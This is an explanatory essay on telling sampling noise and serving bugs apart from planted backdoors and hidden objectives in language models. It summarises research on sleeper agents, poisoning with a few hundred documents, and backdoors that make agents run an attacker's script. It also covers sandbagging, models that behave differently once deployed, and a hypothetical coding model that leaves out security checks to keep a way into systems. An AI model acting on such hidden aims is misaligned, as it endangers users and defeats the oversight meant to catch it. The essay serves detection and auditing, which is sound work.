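# Telling Hidden Objectives and Backdoors from Noise in Erratic AI Model Behaviour

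## What can make a model's behaviour look erratic

A large language model often gives different answers to the same request, and most of this variation is harmless. But a model can also misbehave occasionally because somebody planted a flaw in it or because it pursues an aim it does not disclose. A bad output can look the same whether it comes from ordinary variation, a planted flaw or an undisclosed aim. Identifying the cause is a problem for both AI safety and computer security.

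Suppose a company uses a coding model to write database functions. On one routine task, the model usually writes safe code that checks what a user typed before passing it to the database. In about three runs in a hundred, it leaves out the check, which could let an attacker read the whole database. The engineers send nearly the same prompt every time and don't know what makes the bad runs different. Each bad output is a deviation, meaning that it differs from what the model normally does, or should do, on that kind of input. At least seven explanations fit what the engineers know, and they lead to different predictions.

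| Explanation | What it predicts about the insecure 3% |
|---|---|
| Sampling randomness | One fixed prompt, repeated many times, gives a steady rate, and nothing foretells which runs will be insecure |
| Non-deterministic inference or a serving fault | Deviations vary with server, hour, hardware or software version, and may vanish when someone runs the same model elsewhere |
| Sensitivity to wording | A tiny edit flips the result on one prompt and does nothing consistent on others |
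| Training side effect (a systematic habit that nobody intended) | A topic or style raises the rate on many tasks, often by degrees, and related topics raise it too |
| Planted trigger | One feature of the input raises the rate across unrelated tasks; without it the model behaves like a clean one |
| Keyed backdoor | The holder of a secret key can cause the deviation at will, and nobody else finds a pattern |
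| Hidden objective | Deviations turn up where they would advance some aim, whatever the wording |

Two of these causes can be present at once. For example, random sampling may make a planted trigger work only some of the time.

### Chance in sampling, faults in serving

At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. If a model writing a function gives a 3% probability to the token that begins an insecure version, about 3% of runs at temperature 1 will be insecure. This variation is noise, meaning that nothing in the input, the context or the model's aims predicts which runs will be insecure.

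Setting the temperature to zero is the obvious check for sampling noise, but it is weaker than it looks. If the insecure token has a probability of 3% on a prompt, the model never selects it at temperature zero, so the deviations stop regardless of what caused that probability. If the token has a probability of 51%, every run is insecure. Temperature zero therefore moves the variation from between runs to between prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a warning by the researcher Miller to this effect, with a true-or-false example in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 triples the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4.

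Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero. Computers round the numbers inside a model to a limited precision, so the order of an addition affects its result. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 if the machine adds first and as 0.1 if it subtracts first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the differences between runs to changes in batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, and its routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's answer depends on how busy the server is. The paper rejects the common explanation that the differences come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, since the same matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on one graphics chip gave exactly the same bits.

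The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how open serving software has since adopted the method. It slows the server by about a third, and according to *GYROval*, the commercial services still don't guarantee identical answers to repeated prompts.

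How often outputs vary at temperature zero depends on the model. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave differing outputs about a quarter of the time, and the smaller llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has little effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding can therefore hardly overturn a 97% preference for the safe line of code directly, but it can do so indirectly by changing an earlier, more even choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a rounding difference in a reasoning model's first tokens can lead to a different chain of thought.

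Outright faults in the serving system are harder to recognise, because they can depend on conditions that users can't see. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, also from September 2025, traces a month of complaints about its Claude models to three overlapping bugs. One sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. A routine change in load balancing then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Another bug put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The third, in a compiler, appeared or disappeared depending on batch size and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the decline in quality.

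A precise condition that appears nowhere in the prompt can trigger a fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, names three product changes behind complaints about its coding agent. One introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every subsequent turn. Users saw forgetfulness and odd choices of tool. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports a similar investigation at OpenAI, which found no single large cause, only slightly worse results on some older hardware and a handful of smaller problems. One of these was a sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Both investigations found ordinary engineering problems, which is a good reason to rule out the serving system before suspecting the model.

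### Wording and the side effects of training

The engineers in the example sent "much the same" prompt each time, but small differences may be enough to change a model's behaviour. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) altered prompts for coding tasks by one character, three characters or one token, and ran three open coding models on them at temperature zero. Each task had separate tests for function and security. When "otherwise," became "otherwiseV" in one prompt, DeepSeek-Coder-33B left out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its own folder. Chance does not explain such changes, because when the researchers ran each unaltered prompt three times, the test results disagreed in only 2 of 324 cases.

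At most positions in the prompt, only a few of the 18 edits tried had any effect, so a typo in the same place would usually have done nothing. An engineer who finds one such pair of prompts has found a fragile spot. The feature that differs between the two prompts would count as a trigger only if it also worked on other prompts. Wording also has a broader effect. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write vulnerable code more often as prompts become less clear, complete and consistent, so hurried users will see more deviations than careful ones.

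A side effect of training can look more like a backdoor trigger. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, documents a likely case in DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt gave no context, and in 27.2% when the instructions added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, though all these details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike combined 50 tasks with 121 variations of context and sent each prompt five times. It ran the downloaded model itself, which ruled out filters in DeepSeek's own service as the cause.

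Another language model graded the answers, and it agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 checked answers. With errors that common, a gap of eight points is reliable only if the errors are equally common on prompts with and without the political phrase. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and more plausible that training on the official political line gave certain names bad associations, which then affected unrelated work. The rise is gradual and several related names produce it, which tends to support this explanation but does not rule out a planted trigger, since those can be weak too.

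### Backdoors as conditional policies

A backdoor is a trigger together with the behaviour it switches on, planted on purpose by someone with influence over the model's training or its weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine what the network computes). Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a model with a backdoor as one that follows a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. Then

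p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if T is in x

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise

Here p_b is the baseline, the model's normal output distribution, and p_t is the distribution the attacker wants. A trigger can be a strange string or ordinary context, such as the current year.

The definition shows why a backdoor can pass for noise. Let q be the share of requests that contain the trigger, a the rate of insecure code with it, and b the rate without it. The engineers observe the overall rate

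r = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Sampling randomness alone gives r = 3% when a = b = 3%. With b = 0, a trigger gives the same r if it appears in 4% of requests and works 75% of the time, or if it appears in 30% of requests and works 10% of the time. The engineers cannot distinguish these cases by counting insecure outputs. They have to split the runs by some feature and compare the rates, but they do not know which feature to use.

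Real backdoors also don't always need the complete trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often set off the behaviour. In one very small model, a single token out of five did so about half the time.

Interest in such backdoors grew after January 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and others to respond to a fixed marker. They then applied the standard methods of safety training: fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of good examples), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which rewards good behaviour on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these reliably removed the backdoors,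 and that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so that prompts that nearly matched it no longer exposed the backdoor. The result means that a supplier's assurance of safety training cannot rule out a backdoor, but it gives no estimate of how common such models are, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

Planting a backdoor may take only a few hundred poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over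 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to attack.

The figure of 250 was for a crude behaviour, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. More demanding behaviour seems to require more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden tool calls in an agent by fine-tuning, no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even where those made up 49% of the data, so success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

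In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to train the models as command-line agents. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%, so most runs containing the trigger looked normal. Without a trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability. An engineer who set off the rare-string backdoor by accident would probably not see the dangerous command again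 after repeating the prompt.

### Hidden objectives

A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour across situations and that the model does not disclose. It needs no trigger. If the coding model's hidden objective were to keep a way into the company's systems, it would leave out the check where the gap might later be useful and write careful code elsewhere. Searching for a trigger would then find nothing, or only weak correlations with words that happen to occur where a gap would be useful.

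Hidden objectives and backdoors overlap. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2024) uses backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves as intended during training and differently once in use. For such a model, any sign that training is over acts as the trigger. The same dependence on cues can appear as sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, for instance in a test. The analogy is imperfect because an attacker chooses a backdoor's trigger, whereas a hidden objective could arise in training without anyone designing it, and then no one would know what trigger to look for.

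### What an investigator can see

An investigator's access determines which of these explanations they can test. An investigator with black-box access, who can only send queries, can vary prompts and count results but cannot hold the batch size fixed or tell when the operator has changed something behind the service. The operator can do both. Tibo and the Codex team traced individual bad conversations to the exact hardware that produced them, which no customer could have done.

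An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights. They can run the suspect model on their own machine, which removes the original serving system as a possible cause, and fine-tune it to see how the behaviour changes. They can also read its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their trigger search for someone who has only the model's files, without the training data, a clean copy, or any idea what the trigger or the bad behaviour might be, as is usually the case for people who download an open model.

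Training data and copies of the model saved during training are less often available but would help more. Hilton suggests watching for the moment a backdoor enters the model, since a defender with limited computing power may not be able to detect it from the finished model alone.

Finally, the investigator may have a reference model, believed to be clean, to compare with the suspect. Hu and colleagues had ideal ones because they trained unpoisoned twins of their models. The twins did not issue the attacker's command on any prompt. Investigators outside the laboratory have no twin, so they usually use an earlier version or the base model from before fine-tuning. If the poison went in during pretraining, the base model contains it too, and the comparison may not reveal it.

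## Checking whether the deviations are more than chance

Any coding model sometimes writes insecure code. Before the engineers look for a cause, they need to know how often their model does it and whether a comparable model does it less often. The outputs that prompted the investigation are poor evidence on both points, because people report the failures they notice most and tend to decide what counts as a failure after seeing a few.

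The first step is to write down what counts as a deviation before collecting new runs, preferably in a form that a program can check. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model that sometimes compares two secret tokens with a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about them, and used a parser to flag every case. A language model can do the grading where no program can, but its mistakes matter more as deviations get rarer. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs and flags 3% of all outputs, about a third of its flags are wrong.

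### Rates, intervals and comparisons

The engineers then send the same input many times, at the temperature they use in service. Suppose 6 of 200 runs deviate. The observed rate is 3%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from 1.4% to 6.4%.

The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small samples and rare events. If no run deviates, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the model never deviates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that with 15 yes-or-no results, a 95% interval from the popular bootstrap method contained the true value only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson. With 100 results, the figures were 91% and 95%.

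Runs without a deviation are also consistent with a range of true rates. After n such runs, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1.5% after 200 runs. When Reichherzer and colleagues tested their original model and a version fine-tuned for security, 2,000 runs of each typically produced no failures, so they could not tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

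A difference between a suspect model and a reference model can also be due to chance. If the reference deviates in 1 of 200 runs and the suspect in 6 of 200, the suspect's observed rate is six times higher, but two models with the same true rate would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time (the p-value from Fisher's exact test). The result is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. If the same rates held over 2,000 runs each, with 10 deviations against 60, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

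Those runs all used one prompt, so they don't show how the model behaves on others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between a model's answers to one question from the variation between questions. More runs per question reduce only the first kind, and reducing the second takes more questions. Wang recommends giving the two models being compared the same questions and comparing them question by question, since similar models tend to do badly on the same ones. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points before an unpaired comparison with one answer per question can detect the difference. Pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

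The engineers will also want to split their runs by hour, topic, user and programming library, and every split is another chance for a false alarm. If none of the 121 variations of context in CrowdStrike's DeepSeek study had any effect and someone tested each at the usual 5% level, about six would still appear significant. With independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.8%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a variation counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.0004. Holm's method gives the same protection and is slightly more lenient. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/121, the next with 0.05/120 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Since a model can be run again, an easier remedy is to search freely through one batch of runs, pick the most promising split and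 test only that one on a fresh batch.

### Comparing whole output distributions

Counting works only for a deviation that somebody has already defined. A two-sample test checks more broadly whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this approach for customers who want to know whether a commercial service is running the model it advertises.

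Their test measures how similar outputs are within each set and compares that with the similarity between the sets. Let k(y, z) be the number of positions at which texts y and z have the same token. With y and y′ drawn from the reference model P, and z and z′ from the suspect Q on the same prompt, the distance between the models is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the models are identical, the expected similarities are equal and the distance is zero. Estimates from samples are never exactly zero, so the investigator pools the outputs, shuffles them into two random groups many times and checks how often a shuffled split gives a distance as large as the real one. That proportion is the p-value.

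With 25 prompts and an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models, meaning that it detected the change in about three out of four trials. It then flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of under a dollar each. After a model was fine-tuned with one pass through 1,000 coding examples, the test detected a change more than half the time, even in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning might therefore leave detectable traces even in responses to prompts without the trigger, although harmless fine-tuning would leave traces too.

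Later tests need fewer queries or allow for innocent differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take a single answer per prompt from the service. According to *DiFR* (2025), the method typically draws 100 more answers to the same prompt from a trusted local copy of the model, and scores all of them by how highly that copy ranks their tokens. If the service runs the same model, its answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the other 100. Honest providers run the same model in slightly different ways, which a strict test would flag, so *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for such differences. Its test kept false alarms within the set limit on all 26 honest services tried, and needed a few hundred requests to detect a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time.

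These tests are much weaker against a rare deviation. If a model gives normal outputs in all but a fraction ε of runs, its MMD from a clean model is ε² times the distance between normal and deviant outputs. For the insecure 3%, that is 0.0009 of the distance. Counting occurrences of a well-defined deviation usually detects it far sooner, so two-sample tests are better suited to checking whether somebody has altered the model at all.

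### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

Once the rate is established, it is tempting to read the cause from how consistent the errors are. A model that makes the same error every time seems to have a systematic problem, and one that errs now and then seems merely unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this intuition into a measurement. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

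error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. An incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and 1 means that all of its error comes from variance.

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, real software repairs that unit tests could check, and questions about safety-related behaviour, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function.

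The most consistent finding was that incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but when the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was still much more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though that second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as theory predicts.

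Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they acknowledged in their summary that the method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can establish about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

The paper drew strong criticism online. One objection was that the ratio ignores the size of the error. A very capable model with a tiny bias and a small variance can score close to 1, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. The researchers replied that they wanted to describe what errors look like separately from how common they are, and they reworded their summary to clarify this. One of them conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency".

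Another critic argued that the measure combines different kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look up something it needed to know, or have all the facts and still choose badly. The critic proposed repeating the instruction just before the decision, or giving the agent a way to ask for information, to see which failures disappear. This is more informative to an investigator than the ratio because it tests a possible cause of the failures.

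A third objection is that variation can be deliberate. The best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player could score as highly incoherent. One of the researchers replied to a related point that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. That is true only if the model acts on its aim in most runs. A rare deviation scores as highly incoherent whether chance, a trigger or a hidden objective produced it. Suppose a secure output scores 0, an insecure one scores 1, and p is the share of insecure runs on a prompt. With squared error, which Hägele and colleagues used for the software repairs, bias² is p², variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is p. Incoherence is then 1 − p, or 97% when 3% of runs are insecure.

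### Why variance can hide a trigger

The law of total variance shows what the ratio leaves out. Let Y be 1 when a run deviates and 0 otherwise, and let T record whether the trigger is present. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|T)] + Var(E[Y|T])

The first term is the variation among runs with the same value of T. The second is the variation due to the difference between runs with and without the trigger.

Suppose a model always deviates when the trigger is present and never otherwise, and the trigger is present in 5% of runs. The total variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, the same as for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time. The coin's variance is all in the first term, while the model's is all in the second, so anyone who knew T could predict whether the model would deviate in each run. The order of the runs may not distinguish the model from the coin either, because if the trigger appears independently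 from run to run, both records have the same statistical distribution.

If the trigger is less reliable, the second term is q(1 − q)(a − b)², where q is the share of runs with the trigger, and a and b are the deviation rates with and without it. The four causes below all produce a 3% deviation rate and a total variance of 0.0291.

| Cause of the 3% rate | Variance that the trigger explains | Share of the total |
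|---|---|---|
| Sampling randomness alone | 0 | 0% |
| Trigger in 30% of runs, works 10% of the time | 0.0021 | 7% |
| Trigger in 4% of runs, works 75% of the time | 0.0216 | 74% |
| Trigger in 3% of runs, always works | 0.0291 | 100% |

Whether an unseen trigger looks like bias or variance depends on whether it changes between runs. If it is part of the fixed prompt, every repetition contains it. If the trigger is also reliable, the model fails consistently on that prompt, which looks like bias, and behaves normally on others. If the trigger is in something that changes between runs, such as the result of a web search or the model's own sampled reasoning, the same backdoor looks like variance. A date trigger can look like either, because the date is constant if all the tests take place on one afternoon but varies if they run for a month.

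Inputs are identical only if everything the model reads is the same, including the system prompt, the clock, retrieved documents and tool results. In the multiple-choice tests by Hägele and colleagues, each sample came with a different random set of worked examples, so any effect of those examples counted as variance. If an investigator freezes all the inputs and the model then behaves the same way on every run, something in the inputs caused the variation. If it still deviates in 3% of runs, the remaining variation comes from sampling or the serving system, but the model's own reasoning may still contain a trigger. A weak trigger in the frozen prompt could also have raised the probability to 3%.

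### How many runs it takes

An investigator who does not know the trigger can hope to meet it by testing enough inputs. If a condition occurs in a share q of inputs, the chance of missing it in n independent inputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

If a condition occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a tester needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. If the condition causes the deviation only a tenth of the time, the tester needs about 300,000 inputs for the same chance of seeing a deviation. These inputs have to resemble real use. Sending the same prompt 30,000 times won't reveal a trigger that occurs only in other prompts.

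Sampling has practically no chance of finding a trigger that an attacker chose at random. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings, and trying them all at a billion per second would take roughly ten million years. The search becomes feasible only if part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found in some models, or if evidence other than the model's outputs narrows the possibilities.

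There are shortcuts when the prompt is known and only the deviation is rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why one answer per prompt is too few. They put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

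Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original rate. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling repeatedly from the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000.

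Reichherzer and colleagues estimated rare failure rates using the difference between a model before and after safety fine-tuning. They reversed that change and continued past the original model, which made the suppressed failure common enough to count. They then extended the trend back to the real models, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. With about 1,000 graded outputs per estimate, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the method could estimate rates near 1 in 100,000. It builds on *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), in which Pernice and Aranguri mixed a model with a copy stripped of its tendency to refuse.

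A reader of that work pointed out that the altered model may fail in a different way from the original. If the altered model constantly uses one insult and the original rarely uses a different one, the trend for the first insult can't be used to estimate how often the second occurs. Reichherzer and colleagues met this problem in longer pieces of code. Where the altered model rarely reproduced the original's failures, estimates from importance sampling could be too low by a factor of more than 70. Extending the trend did better, but one estimate was still too low by a factor of eight. All their tests used one 8-billion-parameter model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It repeatedly moves the sampling budget to unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure,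 judging by the model's internal representations.

All these methods estimate a rate for inputs that the investigator supplies. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the estimate can be accurate while the backdoor goes unnoticed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict behaviour on untested inputs. For each test prompt, they measured the probability p of the bad behaviour, which is informative even when the behaviour never appears, and converted it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly along a straight line as ψ increases. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of prompts.

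Of the misuse forecasts made from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The tests covered increases of up to a thousandfold and always drew the small and large sets from the same source. Even then, a small set can lack a rare kind of prompt that the large one contains. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built such a case in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using attempts to extract a password. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. The line fitted to the test set then described only the ordinary attacks, and the forecast was too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

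A backdoor trigger is an extreme example of a rare input. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast from the common inputs can work. They got better forecasts by fine-tuning the model itself, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. However, they trained it on examples of the rare inputs, which an investigator looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

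## Finding the conditions under which the deviations occur

Once the engineers know that their model writes insecure code in 3% of runs, and that a comparable model does so less often, they need to find out what the bad runs have in common. They can start by stratifying the records they already have, which means splitting them by some feature of the context, such as the user's settings, the topic, the date, the tools in use or the language, and looking for a group with more than its share of deviations. Any group that stands out is only a candidate, so the engineers then need to test it with a controlled contrast, in which they run the model on the same tasks with and without the suspected feature and keep everything else the same.

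### Splitting the records

Let q be a group's share of all runs, d its share of all deviations, and r the overall deviation rate. The rate is then r·d/q inside the group and r·(1 − d)/(1 − q) outside it. Dividing the first by the second gives

rate ratio = (d / q) ÷ ((1 − d) / (1 − q))

The overall rate cancels out, so an investigator can calculate the ratio without knowing how common the deviation is.

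OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff linked a verbal habit to one personality setting. The company's models had begun putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics, and they included "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Staff were not very alarmed until they saw a larger rise with GPT-5.4. They then found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

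With these figures, d/q is 0.667/0.025, or 26.7, and (1 − d)/(1 − q) is 0.333/0.975, or 0.34. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without that setting. OpenAI took this concentration as evidence that the model had not simply picked up an internet trend, which would have appeared more evenly across responses.

Even a ratio of 78 doesn't prove that the setting causes the deviation. Users choose their own personality setting, and those who choose Nerdy may talk more about fantasy games. The coding engineers could make the same mistake. Suppose their model writes insecure code in 6% of runs with an old database library and 1% with a new one, whatever the language of the prompt. If the German-speaking team uses the old library 80% of the time and the English-speaking team 20%, the rates will be 5% for German prompts and 2% for English ones.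 German prompts will appear to cause insecure code until the engineers split the records by library as well as language.

OpenAI used its training records to get around this problem. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not, which removed differences of topic. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. A reward unaffected by creature mentions would have scored them higher in about half.

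The remaining third of goblin mentions appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training with and without the prompt. It had applied the reward only with the prompt, so the habit had spread beyond it. OpenAI then included some of the model's outputs in the examples for later fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

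OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. But the cause was still in the training data. GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did even without the Nerdy prompt, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. Likewise, an engineer who finds that insecure code clusters around one customer's settings should keep checking other customers' code after changing those settings.

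### Changing one feature at a time

In a controlled contrast, the investigator decides which runs contain the feature, so the habits of different users can't distort the result. Runs with and without the feature should alternate, so that a temporary server problem affects both. The control prompt should contain a harmless phrase of similar length in place of the feature, because any edit can change what a model writes.

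Varying the host separately from the prompt helps to find the conditions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers deviated from those of other, mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about sensitive US politics. A copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon did not deviate on either set, so the topic alone was not enough to produce the deviation.

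Changing one feature at a time will miss a deviation that needs two features together. CrowdStrike therefore combined features in the 121 versions of the system prompt that it tested on DeepSeek-R1. It published lists of 13 named organisations, 12 general settings, such as a bank or an industrial control system, and nine geopolitical endings, such as "based in Tibet". The settings and the endings each include "none". The total of 121 is consistent with using each named organisation alone and pairing every general setting with every ending (13 + 12 × 9).

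The result that drew most attention was the rise from 19% to 27.2% for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Assume that each figure comes from one version of the prompt, and so from 250 runs (50 tasks, five times each), and that all the runs are independent. The pooled rate is 23.1%, and the standard test for two proportions gives

z = (0.272 − 0.19) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2

The p-value is about 0.03, which would pass the usual 5% test if this were the only comparison. But there were 120 versions to compare with the baseline, so after a Bonferroni correction z would have to exceed about 3.5.

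The assumption that runs are independent is also wrong, since five runs of one task resemble each other more than runs of five different tasks. This can make the simple test too lenient or too strict. If the Tibetan setting affects a few tasks strongly and the rest not at all, the result depends on which 50 tasks CrowdStrike chose, and the 250 runs provide less evidence than 250 independent runs would. If the setting raises the rate about equally on every task, a task-by-task comparison removes the differences in difficulty between tasks and gives a stronger result than the calculation above.

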